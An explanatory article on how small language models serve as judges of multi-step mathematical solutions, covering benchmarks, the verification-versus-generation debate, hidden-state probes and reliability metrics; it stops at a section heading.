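# Small language models as judges of multi-step reasoning, and how judging ability scales with size

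## What judging a multi-step solution involves

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions, as the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* pages explain. A model with "7 billion parameters" has seven billion of these numbers. On a question that takes several steps, such as a mathematics problem, a model can write out the steps before it gives an answer. These written steps are called a chain of reasoning. Each step depends on the ones before it, so one early mistake can ruin an otherwise sound solution.

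A judge is a language model that assesses a solution written by a person or by another model, called the solver. Some papers call the judge a verifier, critic or evaluator, and the solver a generator or student. Judges are often used in AI research to mark answers when researchers compare models, and to supply the rewards when developers train a model by trial and error. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, marks answers to questions on trivia, common sense, science and medicine. It receives the question, the correct answer and another model's answer, and replies yes or no.

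Much of the appeal of a small judge is its low price. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a benchmark of small judges, gives the cost of judging N solutions with a commercial model as N × (αB_in + βB), where B_in is the number of tokens the judge reads, B is the number it writes, and α and β are the provider's prices for each. The cost per solution is small, but N often exceeds ten thousand. Large remote models are also slower, and using one means sending the solutions outside the local network, which may be unacceptable for medical records or exam scripts. A provider can also change the model without notice, after which old and new scores are no longer comparable. A local judge avoids this problem. For example, the Llama judge in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* runs on fixed hardware and software, and its output is almost the same every time.

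### What counts as small

There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, found papers that apply the term to models of 100 million to 5 billion parameters, of 1 to 9 billion, and of up to about 30 billion. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* (2025), the new small models of early 2025 had at most around 10 billion. In the two main benchmarks of small judges, a small model has at most about 14 billion.

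The size cutoff for small models matters in practice because larger models need more memory. At the common setting of 16 bits per parameter, each billion parameters takes up about 2 GB. Sood and Savelka list 3.4 GB for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 16.4 GB for one with 8 billion. An iPhone 17 has 8 GB of memory and a basic MacBook Air has 16 GB, so an 8-billion-parameter judge fits on that laptop only if it is compressed by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Laddha and colleagues ran their largest judges, which have 14 billion parameters, on two data-centre graphics cards with 32 GB each.

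Models with a common design called the mixture of experts have two parameter counts, total and active. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parallel blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The total count includes every parameter in the model, while the active count includes only those used to process a given token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 256 experts, but only nine are active at a time. Model names often include both figures, so "235B-A22B" means 235 billion total parameters and about 22 billion active ones.

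The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes. The total number determines the memory needed, because idle experts still take up space, according to TDWI's *How AI Gets Bigger Without Getting Slower* (2026). The same model can therefore be small by one count and large by the other. Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, has 26.4 billion total parameters and 3.4 billion active ones, according to 葉 (2026), in *思維機器實驗室推開源模型 20GB容量支援地端運算*. It takes up about 20 GB and runs offline on an Apple computer with 32 GB of memory.

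*JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), the other main benchmark of small judges, classifies models by their total number of parameters. It therefore counts Qwen3-30B-A3B as a large model, although only about 3 billion of its parameters are active. Because this model is one of the best judges tested, classifying by active parameters instead would make small models look more capable as judges.

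### A solution with one false step

The tasks that people set for judges are easiest to see on a real case. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a collection of mathematics solutions in which experts marked the first error, print a solution to this problem: find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solver was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In paraphrase, it wrote:

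1. Cosine repeats every 360°, so adding or subtracting 360° does not change its value.
2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine has the same value for an angle and its negative, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This leads to n = 28. The right answer is 152.

Steps 1 and 2 are sound. The claim in step 3 that cosine is symmetric about 180° is true, but the formula given for it is wrong. The correct formula is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208° into 152°. Subtracting the angle from 180° flips the sign of the cosine, because cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The cosines of 208° and 152° are both about −0.883, while the cosine of 28° is about +0.883.

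Step 4 is hard to classify because it is a true statement about cosine, but it concerns an angle that should never have come up. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because later steps, such as this one, can follow valid rules from a false starting point, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call them mistakes.

Zheng and colleagues also print a critique of this solution by the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B-Preview. The model accepts steps 1 and 2, repeatedly reconsiders the symmetry claim, and then tests the formula on 30°. The formula fails because the cosine of 30° is √3/2 and that of 150° is −√3/2. This counterexample is enough to reject the step, and finding it does not require knowing that n is 152.

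### Four judging tasks

People give judges four tasks. Each task changes if the judge also sees a reference answer, which is a known correct answer or worked solution.

The simplest task is to judge a solution correct or incorrect. In reference-free judging, the judge has only the problem and the solution. To reject the cosine solution on good grounds, it has to spot the false formula, solve the problem itself and get 152, or check 28 and find that the signs do not match. If it also has the reference answer, it can compare 28 with 152 without doing any trigonometry. Laddha and colleagues direct their judges to do this. Their prompt for quick verdicts includes the line "Focus only on the final answer, ignore reasoning steps."

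Comparing final answers can miss bad reasoning. Suppose the solver had used its false formula twice, first to turn 208° into −28° and later to turn 28° into 152°. The two errors would cancel, and the final answer would match the reference. Solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with correct final answers, and the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of the solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level math problems. "Correct" can therefore mean that the answer is right or that the reasoning is sound, and a judge that is good at checking answers may be poor at checking reasoning.

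In step-level judging, the judge must identify the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. The correct output for the cosine solution is step 3, which ProcessBench records as 2 because it counts from zero. A judge that knows the answer is 152 can infer that something went wrong, but it still has to find the error. A full worked solution helps more, because the judge can see that it goes from 208° to 152° where the solver went to −28°. The human annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions.

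A judge can also choose between two solutions. For example, the flawed solution, which arrives at 28, could be paired with one that uses cos(360° − θ) and arrives at 152. The judge only has to say which is better, and their different answers are a sign that at least one is wrong. Guessing succeeds half the time. The reference answer makes this choice trivial, but it wouldn't help if both solutions reached the same number by different routes. If both solutions are wrong, the judge still picks one, and its choice doesn't reveal that both are wrong.

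The last task is to give a score, for example from 1 to 5. A teacher who gives marks for method might award the cosine solution a 3, since half of it is sound, and a teacher who cares about the result might award it a 1. A reference answer shows whether the result is right, but not how many marks the sound half deserves. Scores are better suited to work that has no single right answer, such as summaries and conversations. Researchers then have no answer key to check the judge against, so they measure how well its scores agree with those from another source. Laddha and colleagues use scores from human annotators for summaries and scores from two much larger models for conversations.

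### Kinds of judge

Any general-purpose model can act as a judge when given a prompt that describes the task. A prompted model gives its verdict as text and can explain it, as QwQ-32B-Preview did. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. This takes more computation. Laddha and colleagues allow a judge up to 8,192 tokens when it reasons first and 10 when it does not.

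A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. A good one would give high scores to steps 1 and 2 of the cosine solution and a low score to step 3. Zheng and colleagues built one from a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. They replaced the part that produces words with one that classifies each step as right or wrong, then trained the result on steps that people had labelled.

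A decision-only judge returns a verdict with probabilities and writes no text. Sood and Savelka use a closely related design for multiple-choice questions. They replace a model's text output with a single scoring layer and take the option with the highest score. The layer adds just 1,024 parameters to a model of 0.6 billion.

Some decision-only models are also sold commercially. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared one called Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a leading general-purpose model from OpenAI, on deciding whether a document supports a claim. Across 495 claims, the two were about equally accurate and Jev cost 187 times less, but Jev approved 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra approved 14%. The researchers, who work at CustomGPT.ai, do not claim that the result carries over to other tasks. Caution is especially warranted for multi-step solutions,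 because checking a claim against supplied evidence is closer to comparing 28 with 152 than to finding the fault in step 3.

### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

The two main benchmarks appear to give opposite answers about whether a small model can tell a sound multi-step solution from a flawed one, and how that ability changes with size. Bi and colleagues report a significant gap between small and large judges, while Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable automated evaluation does not require large proprietary models. The two papers share an author, Gaurav Srivastava of Virginia Tech, so they do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

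The most likely explanation is that the two papers set different tasks. Bi and colleagues show the judge only the question and the solution. Laddha and colleagues always include the reference answer, and in their limitations they call reference-free judging "a distinct, harder task". On the cosine problem, a judge in JudgeBoard would have to work out that 28 is wrong, while a judge in SLMJury would only have to compare 28 with the reference answer, 152. The benchmarks also use different solvers and partly different problems. Laddha and colleagues tested no judge above 14 billion parameters, so their results cannot show how much a larger one would have gained. Comparing the two papers therefore cannot establish how much of their disagreement comes from the reference answer.

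## Does checking a solution require the ability to solve it?

The usual reason for doubting small judges is an argument with three premises:

1. Without a reference answer, a judge has to establish whether each step follows from the problem and from the steps before it.
2. Establishing that a step follows takes much the same reasoning ability as producing the step.
3. Small models have less of that ability than large ones.

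The conclusion is that small models judge multi-step work unreliably.

Strictly, the premises support only a weaker conclusion, that small models judge such work less reliably than large ones. Their reliability depends on how difficult the work is. If a small model can solve nearly every problem in a set, premise 2 gives no reason to expect it to judge other models' solutions to those problems poorly. The argument matters most for problems near or beyond the limit of what the judge can solve.

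Premise 3 is the least disputed of the three, although a model's reasoning ability also depends on how much it is allowed to write. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) gave two small models competition problems of intermediate difficulty and raised their output limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Excluding problems that a model solved almost at once, the share solved by Ministral-3 3B rose from 0% to 79%, while the share solved by Gemma-4 E4B stayed at 10–12%. Some small models therefore fail because they reach the output limit, and others because the problem is too hard.

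### Why longer solutions are harder to judge

If a judge assesses each step correctly with probability p, and its mistakes on different steps are independent, it assesses all n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. A judge with 95% accuracy on single steps assesses every step of a ten-step solution correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With 99% accuracy, it does so about 90% of the time.

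| Accuracy on each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Small differences in single-step accuracy therefore become large differences in accuracy on whole solutions. In ProcessBench, harder problems also have longer solutions, averaging about five steps for grade-school problems and seven to nine for Olympiad-level ones.

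The calculation assumes a judge must be right about every step, but some judging tasks require less. To find the error in step 3 of the cosine solution, a judge has to accept two steps and reject one, which a judge that is right about 95% of steps would do 86% of the time. To reject a flawed solution as a whole, it only has to object to at least one step, even the wrong one. But to accept a sound solution, it has to accept every step, so a judge that wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps would reject 40% of sound ten-step solutions.

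The assumption that a judge errs independently on each step is also poor. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematical experts mark all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, and then asked models to do the same. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, accepted 94.35% of the correct steps. The solutions average 9.3 steps, so if its mistakes were independent, it would accept about 58% of the fully correct solutions. It accepted 86% of them. Only 42 solutions were fully correct, and they may have been shorter than average, but they would have to average fewer than three steps to explain the difference. More likely, GPT-5's mistakes cluster, because a judge tends to go wrong on several steps when it misunderstands a problem and to get them all right otherwise.

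A judge can also make mistakes in the same places as the solver. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images by having six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling them which model had written each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. If the same holds for multi-step solutions, a model that judges its own work is least reliable on the steps it got wrong.

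A single accuracy figure combines a judge's performance on correct steps with its performance on wrong ones, and the two can differ widely. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify but rejected only 10% of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges generally accept nearly every step.

### Checking an answer

Premise 2 is the most contested part of the argument, because some answers are far easier to check than to find. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification (*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, 2025). A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits. Factoring is more extreme. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second (*Asymmetric generation / verification costs*,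 2024). Programmers can check code by running it on test cases, without reading it closely.

For tasks like these, premise 2 is false. A judge only needs to multiply, which doesn't require knowing how to factor. Something similar may hold for facts. People find it easier to recognise a name in a list than to recall it unaided, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that language models may have the same advantage because a verdict of true or false is a choice between a couple of tokens. Writing an answer takes a series of choices from the whole vocabulary, and each can go wrong.

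Checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Whether checking is easier depends largely on how many answers are acceptable, according to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). When a question has a single right answer, anyone who can solve it can check a proposed answer by solving the question and comparing. When it has many, the solver needs only one and can choose an easy one, while the judge has to assess whatever answer is given. For example, drawing two networks of points and lines that differ in structure is easy, but telling whether two given networks differ in structure can be hard.

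### Checking an argument

In the cosine example, a judge can reject the answer by substituting 28° and seeing that the signs don't match. This takes a calculator and no trigonometry, but it doesn't show which step is wrong.

To name the faulty step, the judge has to examine the formula in step 3, cos θ = cos(180° − θ). If it does not know the correct identity, it can test the formula with a number, as QwQ-32B-Preview did. This is easier than deriving the identity, but the judge still has to pick out this formula to test and choose a number that exposes the error. At 90°, for example, both sides are zero, so the error does not show.

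Many problems have answers that can't be checked by substituting them back into the problem. Wei mentions finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. A judge can quickly confirm that a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, but showing that no smaller hexagon would work requires an argument, which the judge then has to assess.

Arguments, too, can be easier to check than to produce. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as a route through a network, where each point is a state of the reasoning and each arrow is a valid inference. The solver has to find a route from the premises to the conclusion, while the judge only has to confirm that each arrow on the proposed route exists. Premise 2 leaves out this difference. In the cosine problem, the solver had to decide to subtract 360° and then to look for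 a symmetry, but the judge can take those decisions as given and check whether each was carried out correctly.

Checking has less of an advantage over solving when a solution's inferences are hard to see. Solutions in ordinary prose skip steps, and to check whether a skipped step is justified, a judge may have to fill it in, which is a small problem in its own right. Omissions are even harder to catch, because every written inference can be valid while the argument as a whole fails. Pandit and colleagues describe two errors missed by Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. In one, the solver claimed that an equation held in general but had proved it for only one input. In the other, the solver divided a proof into cases and left one out. To notice the missing case, a judge has to work out for itself what the cases are, which is part of solving the problem.

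Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for arguments than for answers, and strongest for arguments with gaps. A judge may have a shortcut for checking whether a final answer is right, but it often has none for checking whether the reasoning is sound.

### What human experts needed

Experience with human judges gives premise 2 some support. The ProcessBench annotators had passed an exam and a tutorial for the task and did not have to solve the problems themselves, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve one. Zheng and colleagues report that this hesitation slowed the work and lowered its quality. When they supplied reference solutions, they still told the annotators to check every step.

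The task remained difficult even with the references. Each solution went to three annotators, and to a fourth and fifth if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, either because no three annotators gave the same result or, rarely, because annotators found no error in a solution with a wrong answer. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the sound solutions to Omni-MATH problems, but on only 48% of the flawed ones. Part of this difference arises because annotators had to name the same step to agree on a flawed solution, whereas they only had to find no error to agree on a sound one.

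Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators official solutions from the start, along with access to the internet, mathematical software and language models. Marking one solution still took 90 minutes on average and up to four hours.

This evidence is only suggestive. Zheng and colleagues report what annotators said, but do not compare the annotators' accuracy with and without references. The annotators might also have been able to solve the problems given enough time, in which case they lacked a solution rather than the ability to find one. Their difficulty still fits the idea that judging an unfamiliar argument involves working out how the solution should go.

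### Learning to check without learning to solve

Researchers can test this more cleanly in models than in people, by training a model to check a task and then seeing whether it can do the task. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is hard in general, but checking one only requires confirming that a line joins each point on the route to the next.

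The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on pairs of routes in which only one was a Hamiltonian cycle. On networks it had not seen, the trained model preferred the correct route 98–99% of the time, depending on how the researchers computed its scores, compared with 50% for guessing. When they asked the model to produce a Hamiltonian cycle, it never succeeded, even on the networks it had trained on.

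A theorem explains how this is possible. One of the two kinds of judge in the experiment scores a response by how much more probable training has made it:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the problem, y is the response, π_ref is the model's probability distribution before training, π is its distribution afterwards, and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ, even if its probability of producing a correct response grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 1, a model that succeeded once in a million attempts before training could become a perfect judge and still succeed fewer than three times in a million.

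A model can thus sometimes judge a solution to a problem it cannot solve. But the answer in this experiment could be verified with a simple mechanical check, and the model was trained specifically on that check, so the result does not show that a small model can judge an argument it could not have written.

Solving ability may not be sufficient either. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to solve problems better did not bring a matching improvement in checking their own solutions. Training in the other direction worked better: models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that learned only to check their own work went on to solve mathematics problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better. The two abilities seem to overlap without being the same. (A later section covers how closely they track each other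 across models.)

Another result is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it appears. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own Olympiad solutions. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But a judge that accepted every step would be right about exactly the steps that were written correctly, so the two shares would be equal. A model can therefore judge a larger share correctly than it wrote correctly by catching only a few errors, as long as it rejects even fewer correct steps.

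### The semantic capacity asymmetry hypothesis

The strongest objection to the argument is that small models may hold more information about a solution's quality than their written verdicts show. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proposes the "semantic capacity asymmetry hypothesis", which holds that accurate evaluation needs significantly less capacity than generation. The paper argues that generation requires planning ahead and keeping a long text coherent, while evaluation only requires detecting inconsistencies and errors. A small model may detect these and still fail to write a sensible verdict. If so, premise 2 is false, and small judges perform poorly because of how people use them.

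The evidence comes from the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it reads a text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers. Li and colleagues call their version INSPECTOR, and train it as follows:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes one solution to each problem in three collections: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).
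2. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, scores each solution from 1 to 5 on consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. It does not see a reference answer.
3. The researchers discard solutions until each of the five scores is equally common.
4. A small model reads the problem and the solution, along with a request for a score. The researchers ignore what it would write and record its hidden states, usually averaging them over all the tokens and compressing each layer to 50 numbers.
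5. A simple classifier learns to predict DeepSeek-V3's score from those numbers. The small model's own parameters do not change.

The researchers tested four small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They had the probe predict either the exact score or only whether it was high (4 or 5) or low (1 to 3). The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-1.7B on the two aspects closest to correctness. F1 has a maximum of 100 and falls both when the probe puts solutions in the wrong category and when it misses solutions that belong in one.

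| Prediction | Method | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, exact score | Written verdict | 25 | 15 | 22 |
| Logic, exact score | Probe | 50 | 59 | 65 |
| Logic, high or low | Written verdict | 62 | 51 | 63 |
| Logic, high or low | Probe | 73 | 84 | 74 |
| Factual accuracy, high or low | Written verdict | 70 | 58 | 50 |
| Factual accuracy, high or low | Probe | 81 | 73 | 87 |

Always guessing "low" would score 45 on the high-or-low task, so some written verdicts are barely better than a fixed guess. The probe does better than the written verdicts in every row. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a correct solution to a problem about two workers climbing ladders. DeepSeek-V3 gave the solution 5 for factual accuracy, and so did the probe on the small model. When the small model was asked to write its verdict, it gave the solution 2, partly because the solver had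 converted each worker's total from feet to inches separately.

### Whether the probe judges correctness

INSPECTOR predicts the scores of a large judge, DeepSeek-V3, rather than correctness. Li and colleagues treat these scores as the truth and never compare them with the known answers, which all three collections include. A probe that predicted the scores perfectly would therefore miss every error that DeepSeek-V3 misses. It could still be a useful substitute that needs less compute than DeepSeek-V3, but it would not show that a small model can tell sound reasoning from unsound.

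The results are also less reliable than they look in the table. Discarding solutions to balance the scores left very small test sets, with only 26 solutions for logic on GSM8K and 31 on GPQA. The probes transfer poorly between datasets. A probe for logic trained on MATH scored only 27 on GSM8K, below the 45 from always guessing "low", and one trained on GSM8K scored 63 on MATH. The original scores were 73 and 84, though the researchers describe the high-or-low results under transfer as comparable. If the probes had detected valid reasoning in general, switching from one set of math problems to another should not have lowered their scores so much.

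A probe may also be reading the difficulty of the problem. Solutions to hard problems are wrong more often, so a probe that recognised hard problems could predict low scores without assessing the solution at all. Bulut shows how large this effect can be, using a measure called AUROC: the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 for guessing. When attempts come from many problems, the measure mixes two comparisons:

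AUROC = λ × AUROC (same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (different problems)

where λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. Bulut reconstructed an earlier probe that seemed to predict success from the first four tokens of a solution. It scored 0.849 across problems and 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem, which is no better than guessing. INSPECTOR has one solution per problem, so λ is zero and its results cannot rule out the same explanation. It does read the whole solution, however, and so has much more to go on than four tokens.

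Probes can mislead in other ways. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that a probe that distinguished three types of reasoning with perfect accuracy was detecting the format of the task.

Studies that train probes on actual correctness give the hypothesis some support. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on a model's hidden states after 48 tokens, before the model had stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. The model's own token probabilities reached only 0.515. Across different questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. But the hidden states still carried some signal about which of two answers to the same question was correct, which the question's difficulty cannot explain.

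Finding the error in a solution is a different task from detecting a wrong answer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters while the models solved hard mathematics problems. The probes detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, a little above the 0.77–0.78 of a classifier that used text features such as the number and length of sentences. The researchers then looked for the step after which the model almost never reached the right answer, even over repeated attempts to continue from there. No single probe located this step better than a rule that used only the length of the solution. That step is not always the first false one, because a model can make a mistake and later correct it. A more direct test of the hypothesis would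 be to train a probe on errors marked by people and compare several solutions to the same problem.

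## How a judge's reliability is measured

The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. Accuracy is misleading because it depends on how many of the test solutions are correct. In Hard2Verify, a set of Olympiad solutions from Pandit and colleagues, experts marked 58% of the steps as correct, so a judge that accepted every step would be 58% accurate. Only 42 of the 200 whole solutions had no errors, so a judge that rejected every solution would be 79% accurate.

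### Separating sound solutions from flawed ones

Researchers avoid this problem by measuring two rates separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. There are two common ways to combine them:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A judge that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%. Its balanced accuracy is 50% and its F1 is 0. Some judges in JudgeBoard come close to this, as the next section shows.

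ProcessBench uses the F1 above, the harmonic mean of the two rates, which stays close to the lower one. The name is confusing because F1 usually combines other quantities, as it did for Li and colleagues' probe, so Pandit and colleagues call the ProcessBench version "balanced F1".

Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 can rank judges differently. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of university-level proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs and rejected 38% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 67% and rejected 65%. Claude scored slightly higher on balanced accuracy (67% to 66%), but GPT-5.2 scored much higher on balanced F1 (66 to 54).

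In step-level judging, a verdict on a flawed solution counts as right only if the judge names the first wrong step, which makes guessing much less successful. A judge that flipped a coin to decide whether a nine-step solution had an error, and then picked a step at random, would correctly judge about 50% of the sound solutions and 6% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 10. Scores for step-level judging are therefore not comparable with scores for accepting or rejecting whole solutions. On Hard2Verify, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had a balanced accuracy of 84% at judging whole solutions and 46% at finding the first error.

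### Verifier gain

Judges often serve as filters: a solver writes solutions until the judge accepts one. What matters then is precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as precision minus the solver's own accuracy. If the solver's accuracy is a, then

precision = a × TPR / [a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR)]

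Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.5. Of 100 solutions, the judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Precision is 54/74, or 0.73, and the gain is 0.13. The table compares this lenient judge with three others, using the same solver.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 | Verifier gain |
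|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 60% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient | 90% | 50% | 74% | 70% | 64 | 0.13 |
| Strict | 50% | 90% | 66% | 70% | 64 | 0.28 |

The lenient and strict judges have the same balanced accuracy and balanced F1, but the strict one is a much better filter. It also takes more compute, because the solver has to generate about three solutions for each one the judge accepts, compared with 1.4 for the lenient judge.

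Gain is positive whenever balanced accuracy is above 50%, but its size depends on the solver's accuracy. The lenient judge's gain falls to 0.02 when the solver is right 95% of the time, because few errors are left to remove. The gain is 0.07 when the solver is right 10% of the time, because most of the accepted solutions are still wrong.

Lu and colleagues tested the formula against real filtering by pairing 12 models with one another as solver and judge and letting the solver try each problem up to ten times. The calculated gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three.

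The formula can still overestimate how much filtering helps, because it pools all the problems. If a solver always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, a perfect judge would have a precision of 1 and a gain of 0.4. But filtering would not help, because the solver never produces a correct solution to the other 40%.

### When correct solutions are rare

On research problems, nearly all the candidate solutions may be wrong, and an expert has to check whatever the judge accepts. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate the expert's workload. If a share p of the candidates is correct, then

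reviews per correct solution found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p × TPR)

When 5% of solutions are correct (p) and a judge accepts 95% of those (TPR) but rejects only 50% of the incorrect ones (TNR), the expert has to read 11 accepted solutions for each correct one. Raising TNR to 90% cuts this to three. Accuracy is misleading here because a judge that rejected every solution would be 95% accurate without finding any correct ones.

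Nie and colleagues also object to AUROC, the measure used to score the probes in the previous section, because it includes every possible cutoff for acceptance, even those that would reject half of the correct solutions. They instead limit the share of correct solutions that a judge may reject, for example to 5%, and compare judges by their TNR within that limit. On Putnam100, a set of competition problems, single verdicts from gpt-oss-120b could not meet the 5% limit, so its TNR counted as zero. When the researchers collected many verdicts on each solution and adjusted how many had to be negative for the solution to be rejected, TNR rose to 38%.

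### Elo ratings and calibration

Elo ratings, which come from chess, rank judges through head-to-head contests. In a typical arrangement, two judges assess the same solution. If only one is right, it wins; otherwise they draw. The expected score of judge A against judge B, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%. After each contest, a judge that did better than expected gains points and the other loses them. The ratings are relative, so they show which judge is better but not how often either is right. They also share a weakness with plain accuracy: if most of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything can win many contests.

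A judge that gives probabilities is well calibrated if about 80% of its verdicts are right when it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping verdicts by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that are right. If a judge reports 90% confidence in 100 verdicts and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration alone does not make a judge useful. A judge that gave every solution a 60% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated on a set where 60% are correct, but it could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Calibration matters most for escalation, where people accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send the uncertain cases to a stronger one.

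### Consistency

A reliable judge should give the same verdict when only the presentation changes. When judges choose between two responses, they may favour whichever comes first. *Veritas* (2026) therefore shows each pair in both orders and counts a judge as right only if it picks the better response both times. A judge that always picked the first response would score 0% under this rule, and one that guessed at random would score 25%.

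Rewording the instructions can affect a judge's score as much as changing the judge. Pandit and colleagues compared two ways of finding the first error on Hard2Verify. One prompt asked for the error directly, and the other asked for a verdict on every step, with the first rejected step counted as the error. gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B were level when asked directly, but asking for a verdict on every step raised gpt-oss-20B's balanced F1 by 12 points and lowered Seed-OSS-36B's by 12, leaving them 24 points apart.

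Judges sometimes give no usable verdict. Lu and colleagues discard such outputs, while Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) count them as wrong in *LeanPRM*. The choice matters most for small models. Before extra training, Qwen3-0.6B gave properly formatted verdicts on fewer than one in five Hard2Verify solutions, and its balanced accuracy was 4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the judges that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67% and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 73%. The larger model gave more unusable outputs, and both scored about 75% on the usable ones.

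### How researchers build step-level test sets

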